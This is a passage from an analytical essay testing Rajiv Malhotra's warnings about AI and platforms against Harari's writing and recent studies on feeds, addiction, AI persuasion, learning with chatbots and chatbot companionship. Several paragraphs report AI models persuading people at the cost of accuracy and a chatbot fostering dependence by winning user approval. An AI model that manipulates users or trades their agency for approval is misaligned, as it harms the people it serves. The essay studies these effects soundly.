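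Malhotra writes that Harari "explicitly advocates" that everyone would be better off handing their decisions to companies like Google. As proof, he quotes a passage in which Harari predicts that "many of us would be happy" to let such a system advise us on what to study, which job to take and whom to marry. Harari adds that, in return, we will have to give up the idea that humans are individuals with free will. Malhotra concludes that Harari thinks all people "should relinquish their humanity to Google".

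The word "should" is Malhotra's. In the passages from *Homo Deus*, Harari describes what people may do and what they would lose by it. He calls his forecast that humanity will next pursue immortality, bliss and divinity "a historical prediction, not a political manifesto" in another extract from the book, which the Finnish fund Sitra published as *We had better understand what is happening and make up our minds*. He adds that if the discussion leads people to choose differently, "all the better". Near the end of the book, he describes all its scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies", as The American Scholar's *More Than Human* notes.

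The book also contains warnings that Malhotra could have used. Harari describes a study in which Facebook's algorithm judged people better than they judged themselves in some areas. On a "more sinister note", he says Facebook could use this knowledge to find swing voters and learn how to sway them. In *Week Three*, Chace quotes the line about humans ceasing to be "autonomous entities" alongside Harari's suggestion that algorithms may develop from oracles into agents and then sovereigns. Harari also doubts Dataism, his name for the outlook that values everything by its contribution to data processing. He suspects it involves "an increasingly skewed view of life" and ends by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms.

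Malhotra's misreading is understandable, because Harari often states a view he is describing as if it were his own, and readers can easily miss the irony in a phrase like "devoted counselling services." Harari also favors handing over some decisions to computers. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview about a 2018 book, he says that letting computers drive would be a very good idea because it could save hundreds of thousands of lives. But asked when it is a bad idea to give algorithms authority, he names decisions about what to study, where to live, whom to marry and whom to vote for, which is almost the same list that Malhotra quotes as advocacy.

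Harari made similar claims elsewhere before Malhotra's book appeared. WAMC's *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (2018) reports his warning that the point of no return will come when a central system controlled by governments or corporations can collect precise data from people's bodies. He told Noema that the supreme authority of algorithms may well turn out to be "just a myth", but that people will believe in it and consent to it.

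Harari's later warnings are stronger. In *Nexus* (2024), he describes AI as an agent that can make decisions and create ideas by itself, and argues that anyone who collects personal data should have to use it to help people rather than manipulate them. In 2025 he called it a paradox that the leaders of the race to build AI say they can't trust their human rivals but expect to be able to trust superintelligent machines. At Davos in January 2026, he asked political leaders whether their countries would recognize AIs as legal persons. Malhotra's charge against Harari was wrong when he made it, and looks even weaker given these warnings.

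Harari calls free will a myth and says people who believe in it are the easiest to manipulate, because they assume nobody can predict or shape their desires. Malhotra disagrees, and thinks denying free will makes people easier to take over. Both dangers are real. Asha may lower her guard if she believes advertising never affects her, and she may not bother to resist if she believes she is only a machine.

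In practice, Malhotra and Harari recommend much the same thing. Harari meditates for two hours a day and goes on retreats of 30 or 60 days without any devices. He does this to learn his own biases and cravings, not to find the Atman, so people can keep the habit Malhotra most wants to protect without accepting the philosophy he uses to defend it.

### Remedies, and what they would change

Malhotra's proposals are brief compared with his warnings, though in 2021 he promised a sequel with concrete ideas for putting India ten to twenty years ahead. His most original proposal is that companies that train algorithms on Indian data should pay for it by sharing their income. He compares data to a plant that a community in the Amazon has long used as medicine. When a drug company isolates the active molecule, patents it and makes a fortune, international rules now give the community a claim to a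 share. The best-known of these rules, the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, leaves the terms to negotiation.

This might be fairer, but it wouldn't reduce manipulation. Unlike a plant, a record of Asha's weak moments can be used against the person who supplied it. Suppose a platform earns 500 rupees a year by showing her advertisements and pays her a tenth of that, 50 rupees. They would then both profit when she spends longer on it. If the government collected the money instead, it would have a reason to leave the business model alone.

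He also wants India to control its data. He objects that Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, let foreigners study the crowds at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage, after Malhotra had personally warned him against it. Malhotra would have invited Indian universities to compete for the contracts. This would keep the knowledge and the income in India, but the pilgrims would still be observed in the same way, and Indian control would protect them only if India collected less data.

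The same problem affects his call for Indian-owned platforms. An Indian platform funded by advertising would have the same reason as Facebook to map Asha's weaknesses, and might do it better because it would know her languages and festivals. Indian ownership would do little for her agency, though it would help national security by making foreign blackmail and censorship harder.

It could even make things worse. Malhotra wants an Indian "grand narrative" to underlie these platforms and give the population a common value system. In the part of the book beginning on page 359, he suggests using AI "to tighten the grip on volatile situations", and says that law enforcement and the spread of this narrative could make AI a force for national stability. He condemns American companies for putting their own values into people's heads, but he proposes that Indians do the same to one another. An Indian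 who rejects the official narrative would have at least as much to fear from such a system as from Facebook.

Public awareness is more promising, because hidden influence works less well on people who know about it. Malhotra wants open debate and hearings at which Indian officials question the technology companies, as American and European officials have. But he says people usually dismiss warnings about manipulation, so awareness alone won't be enough, though it could still lead voters to demand laws.

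He would leave part of the work to an alliance of faiths, which would write principles for "any AI ethics going forward", but he doesn't say what those principles would be. Hindus, Christians and Buddhists disagree about the self, and Malhotra insists on respecting such differences rather than hiding them. They could probably still agree that nobody should profit from another person's compulsions, and a law based on that principle would address the cause of the problem, whoever owned the platform.

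None of his main proposals changes how platforms earn their money. Harari suggests in *Nexus* that if technology companies can't stop manipulating people under their present business model, governments could make them charge users instead of taking their data. The company would still try to keep Asha subscribed, but no advertiser would be paying to reach her on a bad day.

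## Does the evidence support his account?

An advertiser who pays to reach Asha on a bad day benefits only if the message changes what she does. Malhotra assumes that it does, and that platforms can also change what she believes and feels. Researchers can't test whether she has an Atman, but they can test whether a feed changes her opinions or a chatbot makes her lonelier, and they have run large trials of both since his book came out. The trials support him on several points, though most find effects on the average user far smaller than "digital slavery" suggests.

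### What happens when researchers change the feed

For some years the best evidence went against Malhotra. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic one. They reported in 2023 that these users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

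Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off is the wrong way to test its effects, because it may already have influenced users. In the summer of 2023 they ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, which then let people choose a feed with or without the algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

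About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Within this group, switching the algorithm on made opinions about policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

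This is probably because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. This is good evidence for Malhotra, since the platform's influence outlasted the ranking that caused it. But it doesn't show that anyone at X planned the result. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company.

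The same experiment also counts against him, because seven weeks of the algorithm didn't change which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift. Even so, someone who now thinks worse of Ukraine's president but still supports the same party has been influenced without being taken over.

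Dislike of the other party does change when researchers target it directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that used a language model to find hostile political posts in people's X feeds. For a week, it moved these posts lower in the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and added more to the feeds of others. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to three years of change in American polarization.

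Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, which fits Malhotra's claim that influence is often unconscious. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow well beyond 2 degrees over a year of such exposure or level off.

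### Addiction, and the people it affects most

Malhotra's talk of addiction has firmer support. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) use the economists' definition, by which people are addicted when using something now makes them want it more later and they fail to cut down when they mean to. Their evidence comes from an experiment they ran in 2020, in which an app recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on social media and web browsers.

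In the experiment described in *Digital Addiction* (2022), economists paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 8% below that of the control group. The economists gave other participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, without paying them to use it. Of these, 89% tried it, and average use fell by 16%. From these results, the economists estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no trouble with self-control. They also reported that people are partly unaware of the problem.

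Nearly a third of the time goes to something people would not have chosen in advance, which is a serious finding, but it also means they would choose the other two thirds anyway. When the researchers offered people a timer and helped them set it, most used it to stick to their own plans, which people who had surrendered their agency wouldn't do.

Participants differ widely from the average. Poor self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. These figures suggest that perhaps one user in eight loses a great deal of time while many others lose little, whereas Malhotra predicts the decline of "large portions of humanity". The figures may be higher now, because short videos have spread since 2020.

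People can also lose time without being miserable. In the group that Allcott and colleagues paid, overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. A newer estimate, from people who left Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks, is about 0.05 standard deviations.

The American lawsuits over addictive design concern people at the harmful end of this range, many of whom began using the platforms as children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million. Hers was the first of these lawsuits to reach a verdict. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta has appealed.

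In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Meta also agreed to cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. Malhotra had named likes as a source of dependence five years earlier.

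The settlements are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Later test cases have mostly ended in settlements too, and Snap settled in November just before opening statements. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026) quotes one law professor who points out that a settlement admits no liability, and another who says it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm. Meta's $17 billion settlement equals about one month of its 2025 revenue. Meta settled after the head of Instagram had begun testifying, and it may have thought the amount worth paying to end the trial before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to take the stand.

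### Does the psychological map do the work?

Malhotra's evidence for the power of the psychological map includes Facebook's boasts to advertisers. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow objected to this kind of argument in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a reply to Zuboff. He said critics who distrust almost everything else these companies say still believe their sales pitch. He argued that targeted advertising mostly finds people who already want something, and that the companies' real power comes from monopoly.

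The boast could still be true, even though Doctorow gives us a good reason to ignore it. In a 2017 study, Sandra Matz and colleagues showed more than three million women Facebook advertisements for a beauty retailer, some written for extraverts and others for introverts. Matching the advertisement to the woman's personality raised purchases by about half, but only about 390 of the women bought anything. Other researchers objected that Facebook's own system helped decide who saw each version, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

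Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the value of personal knowledge more directly. They had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds. The researchers gave some models the person's existing opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. This personalization shifted opinions by an average of 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale, and never by more than 1 additional point.

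Other methods worked much better. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two psychological techniques did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. One framed the issue in terms of the person's moral values, and the other, called deep canvassing, used sympathetic listening and personal stories.

This result weakens the case for the psychological map, but the models had only a few facts about each person, while Asha's map held thousands of her late-night reactions. A richer map might help more, especially in selling hotel rooms, where the company needs only one impulsive tap.

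There is still reason for concern. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

Malhotra may therefore be right about the danger but wrong about how it works. The owner of a popular chatbot could change many people's opinions while knowing almost nothing about them. If so, the stricter control of personal data he wants for India would offer little protection against this, and his concern about who owns the models would matter more.

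### Memory, attention and learning

Psychologists use the term "Google effect" for the habit of relying on a search engine instead of memory. The name comes from a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who asked people to type trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save their entries remembered less than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers.

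The replication record is mixed. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the hard questions on a larger sample and found no such effect. In 2021 Schooler and Storm did find that people remember saved information less well, provided they trust the computer to save it. But this only shows that people don't bother to memorize what they expect to look up, such as a written shopping list. It isn't evidence that their ability to remember has declined.

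The evidence on attention supports Malhotra better, but only partly. In 2025 Noah Castelo and colleagues reported an experiment in which 467 people agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks but could still call and text. Their sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of aging. Phones evidently distract people a good deal. But if two weeks can undo so much of the damage, Malhotra has little reason to think moronization is unlikely to reverse.

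His worry about dependence looks best supported in education. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, then 17% worse on an exam where nobody could use AI. They didn't realize they had learned less. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and scored about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

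Adults can make the same mistake. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, while those without one averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

These experiments show that people can lose the chance to learn something without noticing, but not that they lose the ability to learn it later. The Turkish students' results also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the chatbot.

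### Bonds with chatbots

Malhotra's five stages end with a machine that replaces human company and steers its user. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested the claim about company. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied whether it used text or a voice and whether the conversations were personal.

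None of these variations had a significant effect in their revised analysis. People who chose to use the chatbot more did end up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the loneliness or the heavier use came first.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closer to Malhotra's scenario, because its researchers adjusted how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. In this 2025 experiment, people felt slightly better right after talking to the relationship-seeking version, but this benefit faded with repeated use. After a month, that version had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health, so the experiment did not find the harm Malhotra predicts.

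A chatbot may also be a poor substitute for company. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial with first-year university students in which texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness and talking to a chatbot didn't. 404 Media reports that the same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier. A year is long for this kind of research, but the decline Malhotra forecasts would take place over a generation.

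The best evidence on deference comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They looked for signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. These effects are close to what Malhotra means by losing agency. The researchers didn't count all deference as a loss, since people can sensibly leave some decisions to others.

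Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate just under that, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These figures mostly measure risk, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next.

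Some of the examples fit the account in Malhotra's book. Some users asked the chatbot what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that carried these risks. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore make people more dependent without intending to.

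Malhotra would call these satisfied users "happy morons". But some people who sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". His theory lacks a way to tell whether someone has lost agency, and regret provides one. If Asha looks back on the advice, understands how she got it and is still glad she took it, we have little reason to say that a machine chose for her.

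### What we know about India

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Canada, while Malhotra worries most about India. Results from X may not carry over, because many Indians get political messages through WhatsApp, where a relative or a party worker sends them and no algorithm ranks them. We also learn little from the chatbot trials about people who use AI in Hindi or Tamil.

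One older experiment does support his fear about Indian elections. During the 2014 general election, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters across India and had them research the candidates on a mock search engine. When the results favored one candidate, voters moved toward that candidate, and most didn't notice the bias. But the researchers asked about voting intentions immediately afterward, whereas in a real election voters would also hear from family, newspapers and the other parties in the weeks before polling day.

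Aarushi Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a much larger experiment on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. Kalra replaced some users' personalized feeds with randomly chosen posts, and they saw 27% less toxic content, mainly because the people most interested in such content spent less time on the platform. When those people came across toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before, and survey answers suggest that some looked for them elsewhere. These users were willing to seek out toxic content without the algorithm, although it may have helped form their taste for it.
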